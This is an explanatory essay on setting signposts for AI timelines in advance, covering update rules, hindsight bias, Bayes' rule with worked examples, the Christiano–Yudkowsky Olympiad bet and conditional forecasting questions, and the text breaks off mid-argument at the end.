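# Setting Signposts for AI Timelines in Advance

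## What a signpost is and why it is set in advance

An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over when transformative AI will arrive, that is, how likely they think it is to come within two years, in the 2030s, after 2100 or never. Transformative AI is AI whose effects on the world are comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Many writers instead forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, which the personal web page *Timeline* (2026) defines as AI that can do any intellectual task people can, at least as well as they do. AGI could arrive years before transformative AI, because factories, hospitals and governments might take that long to reorganise around it. *Timeline* argues that much of the apparent disagreement over dates is about what words mean.

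The rest of the disagreement is about evidence. Clearer Thinking, a website on reasoning, explains in an account for general readers that people with short timelines point to rising scores on standard tests and to AI systems that complete longer and longer tasks. It also acknowledges that high scores do not translate neatly into real-world effects, and a person with a long timeline can rest the whole case on that. So two people can agree on the numbers in every new result and still disagree about timelines as much as before.

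A signpost is a specific future event, named in advance, whose outcome will change someone's timeline. The best-known example is an AI system earning a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly world contest for school students. Forecasters wrote this signpost down years before any system achieved it.

### Forecasts, indicators and tripwires

A signpost has to bear on a more distant question, which forecasters call the ultimate question. Most forecasts are not signposts, since somebody can correctly predict next year's rainfall in Lisbon, or next year's sales of computer chips, without learning anything about when transformative AI will come. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, gives a simple check. A person considers what they would believe about the ultimate question if they learned that the event had happened, and then if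 they learned that it had not. If the answers match, the event is irrelevant. In Molly's illustration, an expert starts by giving the ultimate question about ten percent and ends at thirteen after working through one related event, so the check can also sharpen a vague opinion. Molly rules out events whose criteria overlap with those of the ultimate question. For example, "Transformative AI arrives and unemployment rises" would change anyone's timeline, but only because the event includes the arrival of transformative AI.

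An indicator picked after the fact is harder to tell from a signpost, because the person who cites it may be sincere. Knowing how things turned out changes which facts seem to matter. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 2003 reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff describes giving students in Israel a short account of the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the account, while the others also read one of several endings. All the students rated how much each fact had mattered to the result, on a seven-point scale. One fact was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed that the British had won rated it 5.78 on average, compared with 4.11 among those who believed that the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 among those who knew no ending. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, the historian of Pearl Harbor: "After the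 event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Someone in 2026 who picks out the AI results of 2023 that showed where things were heading also knows what happened next.

A signpost commits a person only to a change of belief, while a tripwire triggers an action. For example, if a developer promises to stop training a model that passes a certain test of dangerous knowledge, that promise holds whatever anyone there believes about AI timelines. The same event can serve as both a signpost and a tripwire, but the two fail in different ways. A commenter on the essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* observes that people leave a building when the alarm rings partly because they have practised since childhood, and suspects that an AI advance chosen as an alarm would change behaviour only if people had trained to respond to it. People don't need such training to revise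 a belief, but signposts usually fail because people lose track of what they believed before.

### What people do with an outcome once they know it

Once people know an outcome, they see it as more predictable than it looked beforehand, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) found this bias in people's memories of their own forecasts. In 1972, before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, they asked Israeli students for the probability of fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as a meeting with Mao or an agreement on a joint space programme. Some time after the trips, without having warned the students, they asked them to recall their probabilities, or to reconstruct any they had forgotten. They then asked the students which of the events had occurred.

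About three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The bias was much weaker for events they believed had not happened, where 57 percent leaned towards remembering lower numbers, a result that is hard to distinguish from chance. Delay made the main effect stronger, with 67 percent of students showing it two weeks after the forecast and 84 percent after three to six months. This matters for AI timelines because signposts often take years to resolve. The groups had only a few dozen students each, but the distortion was large. Fischhoff and Beyth fitted a line to the typical answers, and for an event that a student had originally thought impossible and later believed had happened, it gives a remembered probability of 54 percent.

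Later research has found hindsight bias to be smaller and less consistent than its fame suggests. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17. They also suspected that the bias comes mainly from how people think rather than what they want to be true. If so, honest people are not exempt. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's 1975 experiments: a success in 2021 with 890 participants, and failures in 2024 and 2025. Those experiments did not test people's memory of their own forecasts, however, and the later evidence for bias in memory is more consistent. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, reproduced the effect in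 people recalling their own earlier judgments. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* found that participants who had learned an outcome rated it as less foreseeable and less inevitable than before, yet their memory of what they had expected still moved towards it. It seems that even people surprised by an outcome can misremember having partly expected it.

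People with hindsight bias think they more or less saw an event coming, so they see no reason to revise the view that failed to predict it. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) therefore treats the bias as a form of overconfidence.

Even with perfect memories, people could dispute what an event means. A sceptic whose "impossible" test an AI system has just passed can say that the test never measured anything important, and an enthusiast whose predicted breakthrough failed to arrive can say that it was never a good measure of progress. Either may be right. The discussion thread *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* contains an example. It concerns a graph by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, of the length of the tasks that such models can complete. When a reader asked the critic Witkin how far the graph should change people's views, Witkin replied that "the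 proper update is zero". Witkin had detailed objections to the research behind the graph, and they may be sound. But Witkin and those who found the graph alarming all gave their verdicts after the result was known, so an outsider can't tell which of them would have said the same if the line had been flat.

### Pre-registration in science

Scientists have the same trouble with their own hypotheses, and many now deal with it by pre-registering their studies, which means writing down their research questions and analysis plan before they see the results and posting both to an independent registry. Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017) argue for this in *The Preregistration Revolution* by distinguishing prediction, which new data can prove wrong, from "postdiction", an explanation that researchers build from data they already have. Postdiction can pass for prediction when the original prediction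 was vague. In their example, a medical researcher predicts that a treatment "will improve health", measures five health outcomes, sees a benefit in one of them and concludes that this was the outcome that mattered. Researchers who pre-register can still look for patterns afterwards, but readers can see which claims were made before the results were known.

Nosek and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is stronger in theory than in experiment. They cite a study of clinical trials in which the share of positive results dropped sharply once researchers had to register their main outcomes in advance, but that evidence is correlational. They also cite a sample of pre-registered studies in which 40 percent of the published papers left out at least one experimental condition and 70 percent left out at least one outcome variable. Although registration did not prevent these omissions, it allowed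 outsiders to count them.

A second benefit, according to *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, is that researchers who must write down a hypothesis have to think harder about the causes they are assuming. But a written hypothesis is not enough. In *Reply to Ledgerwood*, Nosek and colleagues call a prediction without an analysis plan "inert for falsification", because nothing fixes how the data will count for or against it. The same problem arises when someone says that an AI milestone "will be very telling" without saying how the result will count as evidence.

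### The four parts of a signpost

A complete signpost therefore has an event, a deadline, resolution criteria and an update rule. Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether the outcome is yes, no or neither. An update rule states in advance what one will believe after each possible outcome. Suppose Marta expects transformative AI only late in the century, mainly because machines are still clumsy in the physical world. In January 2027 she publishes the following signpost.

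| Part | Marta's version |
|---|---|
| Event | A robot on sale to the public cooks dinner in a home that it has never entered before. |
| Deadline | The end of 2029. |
| Resolution criteria | Yes, if a certain consumer magazine reports that a robot cooked three dishes from Marta's list, in three homes of the magazine's choosing, with nobody steering it from a distance. No, if the magazine has reported no such success by the deadline. Neither, if the magazine has closed or has stopped testing appliances. |
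| Update rule | After a yes, Marta will think transformative AI more likely to arrive before 2045 than after. After a no, she will keep her present view and hold it a little more firmly. |

Without the deadline, Marta's signpost could never resolve as no, since the robot might always be a year away. Without the criteria, people would argue over whether the first promotional video with a hidden human operator counts. Without the update rule, Marta could watch the robot serve dinner, dismiss it as a clever appliance, and keep her view unchanged. Her rule changes her view more after a yes than after a no, which is reasonable because she already expects a no. Other people write the rule as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the event is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is.

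Marta may decide in 2028 that her rule was foolish. Nosek and colleagues let researchers depart from a registered plan if they report the change and explain it. That practice also suits signposts, since readers can judge Marta's reason for the change against her original rule.

### Where people record signposts, and how questions resolve

The original text has to be somewhere that others can find it. Many people use forecasting platforms, which are websites that publish questions about the future with their resolution criteria and record everyone's forecasts. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started one of these, Metaculus. It asks users for probabilities, combines them into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, and scores each forecaster when the answer is known. Some of its questions ask for a date, and forecasters answer by spreading probability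 over a range of dates, as they would in a timeline. Manifold is a prediction market where users buy and sell shares in "yes" and "no" with play money, and the price serves as the forecast. An ordinary question on either site includes an event, a deadline and criteria, but forecasters have to write the update rule themselves.

Expert panels go further into the reasons behind a forecast. Organisers such as the Forecasting Research Institute bring together AI specialists and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The psychologist Philip Tetlock reported in a class published by Edge (2015) that teams of superforecasters did much better in such tournaments than ordinary teams or prediction markets. Tetlock (2025) lists two 2025 papers on such panels, one about a tournament on threats to human survival and the other about how far people on opposite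 sides of the AI-risk debate change their minds.

Others publish a post. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* describes two routes to AGI, the slowest that seemed defensible and a fast one, and lists events that should show which one the world is on. On the slow route, the gains from simply enlarging models and their training data peter out. In a post, the author can state an update rule in their own words, but there is usually no independent judge.

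On a forecasting platform, someone judges the outcome, and that judgment is the question's resolution. Metaculus once asked whether unemployment in the United States would stay above five percent through November 2021. The rate fell below five percent, so the question resolved no. Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract and tries to follow them as written. Under its competition rules, the company makes the final decision.

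Some questions are annulled, which means that the platform closes them without a yes or a no and no forecast on them earns a score. Metaculus annulled a question on whether Facebook would introduce a feature explaining its news-feed recommendations before 2026, because Facebook had already done so before the question opened. Since April 2023 the site has used two labels, "ambiguous" where nobody can establish what happened and "annulled" where the facts are clear but the question's wording or assumptions have failed. Manifold's label is "N/A". All of these are scored the same way, so "annulled" can stand for any of them. For events that only partly happened, the Manifold page *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* recommends that the creator resolve the question to a probability instead, such as 75 percent yes. An annulment triggers neither half of an update rule. If Marta's magazine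 went out of business in 2028, she would learn nothing about robots from that, so her timeline should stay the same.

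## Stating beforehand how much each outcome will change a belief

Marta's update rule gives the direction in which each outcome should change her belief, and one rough threshold. Somebody would need numbers to check whether she followed the rule or whether it made sense. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, provides them by relating what a person believed before an event to what they should believe after it.

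### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is easiest to use with odds. A person who gives short timelines 75 percent and long ones 25 percent has odds of 3 to 1 on short timelines, or simply 3. When an event happens, or fails to happen, the odds change as follows:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Suppose Jonas gives even odds to short timelines, in which transformative AI arrives by 2040, and long timelines, in which it arrives later or never. He thinks a certain signpost has a 60 percent chance of happening by its deadline if timelines are short, and a 20 percent chance if they are long. If it happens by then, the likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3, so his odds become 3 to 1 and he should raise his probability of short timelines to 75 percent. If it doesn't, the ratio is 40/80, or one half, so his odds become 1 to 2 and he should lower that probability to 33 percent.

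The update depends only on the ratio of the two chances, so an unlikely event can change a belief as much as a likely one. If Jonas had put the chances at 6 percent and 2 percent, a yes would still have taken him to 75 percent. A no would have had a ratio of 94/98 and left him at 49 percent.

### The averaging check

Before the deadline, Jonas expects a yes with a probability of 40 percent, halfway between 60 and 20. Weighting his two possible future beliefs by their probabilities gives

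0.40 × 75% + 0.60 × 33.3% = 30% + 20% = 50%

which is where he started. This has to be so. His 50 percent consists of a 30 percent chance that timelines are short and the signpost happens, and a 20 percent chance that they are short and it doesn't. The outcome only shows him which part of that total he can discard. If his future belief averaged 60 percent by his own reckoning, he would already have a reason to believe 60 percent today.

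Jonas would fail the check if he planned to move to 75 percent after a yes and stay at 50 percent after a no. Weighted by the 40 percent chance he gives a yes, those figures average 60 percent, and a bookmaker could profit from the gap. She pays Jonas $50 for a timeline ticket that will pay $100 if timelines turn out to be short, and he pays her $10 for a signpost ticket that will pay $25 on a yes. Jonas considers both prices fair. When the signpost resolves, she sells the timeline ticket back to him at the price he then considers fair, $75 after a yes or $50 after a no. He loses $10 either way. After a yes, he loses $25 on the timeline ticket and makes $15 on the signpost ticket. After a no, he breaks even on the timeline ticket and loses the $10 he paid for the signpost ticket.

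Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. *The Perils of Overreaction* (2024) builds on this classical argument with its own model, in which a hostile party can inflict unlimited expected losses on someone whose beliefs move further than Bayes' rule allows, but can't exploit someone whose beliefs move too little. This result must depend on which bets the model permits, since the bookmaker above profits from Jonas's failure to react to a no. Still, it gives people who are unsure how strong a signpost is some reason to choose the smaller number.

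The check also means that a person's present belief, her probability for the signpost and her belief after a yes together determine what she must believe after a no. Suppose Marta gives transformative AI before 2045 a 30 percent chance, gives the dinner-cooking robot a 10 percent chance, and promises to go to 55 percent if the robot succeeds. If it fails, she must go to about 27 percent, so holding her view "a little more firmly" means a drop of three points.

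People also can't learn much from the arrival of something they already expect. Someone who assigns a 25 percent probability to transformative AI and an 80 percent probability to reaching a signpost cannot coherently plan to raise the first estimate above about 31 percent if the signpost is reached, because 80 percent of any higher figure would exceed the original 25 percent. Only the signpost's failure could change their estimate by a large amount.

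A rule can pass the check without being sensible. Jonas could have chosen his 60 and 20 percent arbitrarily, and the average would still be 50.

### Christiano's rule for an Olympiad gold

In February 2022, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano stated how much one outcome would change his AI timelines. His post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* concerned a disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, over whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this an 8 percent chance. He wrote that a gold would perhaps raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 percent to 40 percent, "or something like that".

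Those figures imply a likelihood ratio of 2, since a probability of 25 percent is odds of 1 to 3 and 40 percent is odds of 2 to 3. Christiano was treating a gold as twice as probable in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2040 as in one where it doesn't. Given the overall probability of 8 percent, a gold would have a chance of roughly 12.8 percent in the first world and 6.4 percent in the second.

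Christiano gave no figure for the case where no gold came, but the averaging check settles it. If x is the belief after a no, then

0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × x = 25%

and x is about 23.7 percent. A gold would add fifteen points, while four Olympiads without one would take away little more than one. An observer who saw Christiano barely move after a no could not have called that stubbornness. As it happened, the gold came in 2025.

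The post also described how the same event would change another belief. Christiano gave a 30 percent chance to a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and expected to raise that to 50 percent after a gold. These figures imply a likelihood ratio of 7/3 and a probability of about 28 percent if no gold came.

Christiano also said that a gold medal would be little evidence about whether extrapolating trends is a good way to forecast, since theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate. It would also be little evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, since few people had been investing in theorem proving. A silver or bronze would not change his view at all. These exclusions are as much a part of the rule as the 40 percent, because they make it harder for anyone, including Christiano, to cite the result later in support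 of whatever they like.

### Credit for the better forecast

An observer might also want to know how much more to trust whichever forecaster did better. Christiano proposed to measure this in bits. Each bit doubles the odds, so the credit is the base-2 logarithm of a likelihood ratio, with the two forecasters as the rival hypotheses. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", which Christiano eventually treated as exactly 16%.

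| Outcome | Ratio of the two forecasts | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | 16/8 = 2 | 1 bit to Yudkowsky |
| No gold | 92/84 ≈ 1.095 | about 1/8 bit to Christiano |

The unequal rewards are fair to both because each could expect to gain by his own probabilities, Yudkowsky about 0.05 bits and Christiano about 0.04. These amounts are small, and Christiano remarked that such updates are "slow going" and that a bigger portfolio of bets would be better.

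The scheme also explains why "at least" had to be removed. Someone who leaves the number open can claim the large reward of a high forecast after a success and the small penalty of a low forecast after a failure. Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want more than one bit for a gold, and invited a higher forecast. At 32 percent, Yudkowsky would have gained 2 bits from a gold or lost about 0.44 without one.

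Christiano had originally added that if an observer gave the two equal weight at the start, a gold should give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight, and no gold should give Christiano 1.1 times Yudkowsky's. In one commenter's play-money example, each forecaster starts with 1,000 units, and Christiano stakes 333 against Yudkowsky's 37. Christiano then finishes with 667 and Yudkowsky with 1,333 after a gold, or 1,037 and 963 without one.

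Another commenter objected that doubling was "far too strong", since neither man seemed to have put much effort into the Olympiad question, and proposed factors of about 1.05 and 1.005 instead. Those figures would be right if the two men's general views of AI, rather than their guesses about one contest, implied probabilities of about 9.5 and 9 percent for a gold. Christiano replied that the doubling came from treating the forecasters as if they were betting their credibility in a market, and gave two reasons for observers to move less. The bet compared a few hours of each man's thinking, while observers want to know whose model of AI is right. Observers also have other evidence about both men, which overlaps with this result. Christiano agreed that the doubling was unreasonable as a recommendation and moved it to a footnote.

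The objection doesn't invalidate the one bit as a score for two forecasts about a contest. But anyone who wants to use it to decide how much to trust the forecasters on other subjects must also judge how closely those forecasts reflected their deeper views.

### Early answers and silence

The commenter who objected to the doubling also wanted a gold in 2022 to count for more than one in 2025. We can see why timing matters by giving Jonas's signpost a deadline three years away and assuming that, under each hypothesis, its monthly chance of happening stays constant until it happens. If timelines are short, its 60 percent chance over the 36 months works out to about 2.5 percent a month, while if they are long, its 20 percent chance works out to about 0.6 percent a month.

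Each month without the signpost is then weak evidence against the hypothesis, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.98. The signpost's arrival multiplies the odds by about 4, but the months without it will already have lowered those odds.

| Month | Jonas's belief in short timelines if the signpost has still not happened | His belief if it happens in that month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5% | 80.3% |
| 12 | 44.2% | 76.7% |
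| 24 | 38.6% | 72.3% |
| 36 | 33.3% | 67.5% |

The ratio of 3 in his original rule is an average over these possible dates. If he uses the dated version, he must not also apply the full drop for a no when the deadline passes, because he has already applied it a little each month.

The constant monthly chance is a simplifying assumption. The Olympiad happens once a year, so the lack of a gold medal provides new evidence only once a year. If an event is impossible before 2028 under both hypotheses, its absence before then doesn't favor either one.

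Other news can cause part of an update before the outcome is known. Suppose that in the spring of 2025 Christiano had come to put the chance of the gold at 70 percent, because of results that bore on transformative AI only by changing the chance of the gold. The rule would already have put Christiano's belief at about 35 percent (0.70 × 40 plus 0.30 × 23.7), and the medal itself would have added about five points. Someone whose belief barely changes on the day may have made most of the update earlier, so it helps to record the current belief from time to time, not just at the start and the end.

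### Signposts with a common cause

Marta might list a robot that folds laundry alongside her robot that cooks dinner, and Jonas might give each a likelihood ratio of 3. If both robots succeed, Jonas can multiply the ratios only if, under each hypothesis, one robot's success doesn't change the other's chances. The combined ratio is then 9, which moves even odds to 90 percent.

Suppose instead that both robots depend on the same cheap mechanical hand. Once a robot has cooked dinner, Jonas gives the laundry robot a 90 percent chance of succeeding if timelines are short and 80 percent if they are long, because the hand now exists in either case. The laundry result then has a likelihood ratio of 90/80, or 1.125. The combined ratio is about 3.4, so Jonas should put the probability of short timelines at 77 percent. Failures overlap as well. If neither robot works, he should drop to about 31 percent,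 compared with 20 percent if the signposts were independent.

If the two events had always occurred together, the combined ratio would have stayed at 3, no matter how many chores he added to the list. AI signposts are especially likely to occur together because a single new training method can raise scores in mathematics, programming and law within the same month. Someone who names ten tests that all depend on that method has made one large bet, but may think the tests are independent.

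The remedy is to state each ratio assuming particular outcomes for the earlier signposts, as Jonas did with his 90 and 80 percent. The number of combinations grows quickly with each added signpost, so a few signposts with separate causes are easier to handle than a long list. The bigger portfolio of bets that Christiano wants would also need bets with separate causes.

### Whether people keep to their rules

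Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes a test of this on political experts. For the whole project, Tetlock gathered 82,361 forecasts over two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007, *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*). In one part of it, Tetlock asked experts how confident they were in their own view of the forces at work, how probable an outcome was if that view was right, and how probable it was if a rival view was right. These judgments, which Tetlock called reputational bets, implied how much each outcome should change the experts' confidence. After the outcome, Tetlock asked for their confidence again and compared the actual change with the implied one.

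The results depended on how the experts thought. Tetlock divided them into "hedgehogs", who interpret events through one favourite theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and tolerate ambiguity. LeCompte reports in *Expert Political Judgment*, a review named after Tetlock's book, that when events went against their predictions, foxes made 59 percent of the required change in belief and hedgehogs made 19 percent. When events favoured their predictions, foxes made 60 percent and hedgehogs 80 percent. Collins adds in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that hedgehogs changed their beliefs in the wrong direction in some of the exercises.

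Applying these averages to Jonas's signpost shows how much damage the hedgehogs' pattern could do. Suppose several people start very close to 50 percent, each leaning slightly one way.

| Person | Belief in short timelines after a yes | After a no | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 75% | 33% | 50% |
| Fox leaning short | 65% | 40% | 50% |
| Hedgehog leaning short | 70% | 47% | 56% |
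| Hedgehog leaning long | 55% | 37% | 44% |

The fox updates too little after either outcome, and so passes the averaging check. The hedgehogs fail it in opposite directions. Two people who agreed almost exactly beforehand end up 15 points apart after a yes and 10 points apart after a no, although the signpost was meant to bring them closer together.

LeCompte lists seven defences that experts used when a forecast failed: the test was logically flawed, an improbable shock intervened, the outcome was a close call, the forecast was right but early, such things are unpredictable, the mistake was on the safe side, or it was bad luck. Some of these can be true. Someone defending an AI timeline can hardly claim to have been "right but early", though, because a timeline is a claim about the date. Collins notes that experts often excused their own failed forecasts as near misses, but almost none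 excused other people's that way. *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (2012 online edition of a chapter printed in 2002) found that experts who strongly preferred simple explanations and firm conclusions were the most overconfident and clung most to their old beliefs.

Another of Tetlock's findings suggests why a written rule might help. According to Collins, few experts spontaneously asked how probable an event would be if their own view were wrong. Without that probability, they couldn't calculate a likelihood ratio. Jonas, for example, needs both his 60 percent and his 20 percent to work out how much the outcome should change his timeline.

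Political experts answering a questionnaire may behave differently from people who publish rules for changing their beliefs about AI. Collins points out that many of the experts' judgments were probably off the cuff, with little at stake and no public embarrassment. Someone who has posted a number under their own name has more reason to stick to it, but perhaps also more reason to defend the view behind it.

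Stubborn forecasters can also be useful. Tschoegl and Armstrong argue that clients consult hedgehogs to learn the range of possible futures, and that a hedgehog who drifts towards the consensus becomes a "redundant" fox. Collins reports that the hedgehogs' average forecast was about as accurate as the foxes' average, because the hedgehogs' extreme errors cancelled out. Stubborn forecasters might therefore help someone surveying many timelines, but two people can't resolve a disagreement unless at least one of them changes their mind.

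Newer laboratory experiments compare people with Bayes' rule rather than with their own rules, but they show specific mistakes that a written rule could prevent. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) found that the size of participants' updates hardly depended on what they had believed before, as if they moved by a fixed amount each time. Under Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio multiplies the odds, so the change in percentage points depends on the starting belief. If Christiano's probability had fallen to 5 percent before the gold, adding fifteen points would have given 20 percent, while a likelihood ratio of 2 would have given less than 10. It is therefore better to write down the ratio, since a starting belief can change a lot before a signpost resolves.

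*Fooling Yourself* (2026) studied signals that carry no information, for which the likelihood ratio is 1 and belief should not change. In one version of the experiment, called Story, many participants responded to such signals by moving to exactly 50 percent, often from far away. Someone who had reached 80 percent on other grounds makes the same mistake if they respond to an annulled signpost by saying that nobody can know, because they discard the evidence that led them to 80 percent.

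### Unforeseen details and the case against binding rules

A rule written years in advance may omit details that affect how much an event should change a belief. In the comments on Christiano's post, a former Olympiad silver medallist who had served on the jury of another mathematics contest pointed out that five problems in the 2015 Olympiad were of kinds that dedicated programs might solve by brute calculation. A program could have scored 35 of the 42 points that year without being close to solving the remaining problem. A gold medal won that way would be much weaker evidence about transformative AI than one won by a general system.

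Bayes' rule supports this objection because it requires people to use everything they have learned, including how the gold was won. Suppose Christiano had split the 8 percent into a 4 percent chance of a gold from a specialised program and a 4 percent chance of a gold from a general system. Suppose also that the specialised gold was equally likely whether or not transformative AI arrives by 2040, so that only the general system's gold was evidence about timelines. Christiano should then stay at 25 percent after a specialised gold and move to 55 percent after a general one. The promised 40 percent is the average of the two, so it would be too high in the first case and too low in the second.

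But the same arithmetic limits how people can use details to adjust an update. Before the event, the possible adjustments have to cancel out, so if some details would weaken the update, others must strengthen it. Tetlock's hedgehogs had many details to cite when their forecasts failed. If a forecaster always finds after a failed forecast that the details made the result less impressive, the details are probably not the real reason for the smaller update.

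Forecasters can write the most obvious branches into the rule, as Christiano did when he said that a gold in only some of the years, without a solution to the hardest problems, would produce a smaller update in the same direction. When an unforeseen detail comes up, they can depart from the rule openly, as researchers may from a registered plan. The rule is then a default, and readers can count how often a forecaster departs from it and in whose favour. Recording the reasoning matters as much as recording the number. When the gold came, one commenter on Christiano's post admitted to having lost track of which models of the world had produced the disagreement.

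A forecaster can also fix how a prediction will be scored without fixing how much the outcome will change their belief. Christiano had made a separate prediction about the hardest problem at each Olympiad, and commenters warned that a machine might be able to solve that problem by brute force. Christiano accepted losing credit if that happened, but would treat it as a forecasting error rather than as evidence about AI.

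## Conditional forecasting questions

Jonas had to supply every number in his update rule himself. Forecasting platforms can collect such numbers from many people through conditional questions, which are about one event, assuming that another does or does not happen. The usual format is the conditional pair, which Metaculus (2023) introduced for yes-or-no questions.

### How a conditional pair works

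A conditional pair joins two questions, a parent and a child. Forecasters estimate the probability of the child twice, once assuming the parent resolves yes and once assuming it resolves no. In Metaculus's first example, the parent was Bing reaching a 5 percent share of the search market by March 2024, and the child was Alphabet, Google's owner, falling below $1 trillion in market value by 2025. Forecasters gave Alphabet's fall a 56 percent chance if Bing reached that share and 44 percent if it didn't.

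When the parent question resolves, Metaculus annuls the branch that did not happen. If Bing fell short, the site would discard the forecasts behind the 56 percent figure and score those behind the 44 percent figure as usual.

If the parent is a signpost and the child is the ultimate question, the two branches together form an update rule. Suppose the parent is that an AI agent runs an online shop at a profit for six months, without human help, by the end of 2027. Nadia gives this a 40 percent chance. She puts AGI by 2030 at 45 percent if the shop succeeds and 20 percent if it doesn't. The averaging check gives

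0.40 × 45% + 0.60 × 20% = 18% + 12% = 30%

so her forecast for AGI by 2030, with no conditions attached, must be 30 percent. If she had said 25 percent, at least one of her four numbers would have to change. She could lower the shop's chance to 20 percent, for example, or lower the second branch to about 12. If she had said 50 percent, no change to the shop's chance could help, because an average of 45 and 20 can't lie outside them.

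On a platform, different people may answer the parent question, the child question and the conditional pair, so the crowd's forecasts can be inconsistent even if each person's are consistent. Inconsistency in a single expert's answers may be useful. Molly allows it and treats it as a sign that thinking about the parent question changed the expert's mind about the child question.

### Arrival dates as the child

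Metaculus later extended conditional questions to children whose answer is a number or a date. The parent still has to be a yes-or-no question, but forecasters enter a whole probability distribution for each branch. In Metaculus's example, they forecast when people will reach Mars if SpaceX reaches orbit, and when if it doesn't. Nadia's two distributions for AGI might look like this:

| AGI by | If the shop succeeds | If it fails | Overall |
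|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 45% | 20% | 30% |
| 2035 | 70% | 35% | 49% |
| 2040 | 80% | 42% | 57% |
| 2050 | 90% | 50% | 66% |

As before, a weighted average of the probabilities in each row combines the two branches correctly, but a weighted average of the median dates does not. Nadia's median is about 2031 if the shop succeeds and 2050 if it fails. Weighting those years by 40 and 60 percent gives 2042, but her overall median is about 2036.

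FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, the documentation for an automated forecasting service, recommends looking at each branch separately because blending them hides why the date is uncertain.

### Conditional forecasts about AI

Few public conditional questions concern AI timelines, and most have few forecasters. In one Metaculus pair, the parent is human/machine intelligence parity by 2040 and the child is restrictions on computing capacity in the United States before 2050. Its 52 forecasters put restrictions at 30 percent if parity comes by 2040 and 15 percent if it doesn't. Because the timeline is the parent, dividing the first forecast by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which is 2. Someone who trusts the forecasts and learns only that restrictions have arrived should therefore double their odds on parity by 2040. However, the restrictions might not come until the 2040s,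 which would be too late for a signpost.

Other questions apply only if the milestone arrives. One is about how many months will pass between the first "weakly general" AI, defined by a fixed set of tests, and the first superintelligent one. In October 2025 the median was 32.8 months, and forecasters on Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) expected the weaker system in October 2027. By July 2026, according to Metaculus, the median interval had fallen to 28.1 months, among 357 forecasters, and the expected date of the weaker system had moved to September 2027. Adding the two July medians puts superintelligence around January 2030. The site's median for a stronger form of general AI was later, November 2030, even though a superintelligent system ought to qualify as one. The inconsistency may be smaller than it looks, because medians don't add exactly and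 different people answered each question.

Alongside *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), Metaculus listed a question on how long AGI would take to arrive after an AI passed the "silver" Turing test. In October 2025, the 41 forecasters on that question gave a median of 1.33 years. Such questions give no forecast if the milestone is never reached, and sometimes nobody can establish whether it has been, as when Metaculus closed *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* as ambiguous.

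Resolved examples are rarer. Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023), a tournament that ran from October 2023 to December 2024, had about sixty conditional questions. In one of them, 11 forecasters gave a 1 percent chance of a treaty about AI between the United States and China if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and a 5 percent chance otherwise. The condition was met and there was no treaty, so the 1 percent forecast did well. Metaculus annulled the 5 percent forecast, whose accuracy can't be tested. No public conditional question with an AGI date as its outcome seems to have resolved by late 2026.

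Many people want forecasts with a war over Taiwan as the parent, because factories there make almost all the chips used to train the most advanced models. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that a war would slow AI by cutting the supply of computing power, and criticizes the existing forecasts of AI timelines given such a war for being over two years old. On Manifold, traders in *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?* put the chance at 18 percent in December 2025. But on the Metaculus question about weakly general AI, a list of "key factors" included a Taiwan war as a reason to expect an earlier date, with 27 votes. Those votes may not mean much, since another factor on the list, an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna, had 22.

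The Manifold market resolves N/A if there is no war. Even a war might not settle the question. One commenter wrote that "it's not really possible to know the counterfactual when you're down one timeline".

### Association and causation

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that people misuse conditional forecasts when they read them as the effects of decisions. A conditional forecast gives P(A|B), the probability of A if one observes B, but a policymaker needs P(A|do(B)), the probability of A if somebody brings B about. In Dynomight's example, people with high vitamin D levels are about 56 percent as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomized trials suggest that the vitamin itself helps only a little.

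Suppose the United States might ban all exports of advanced AI chips, and its intelligence agencies know better than the public how close AGI is.

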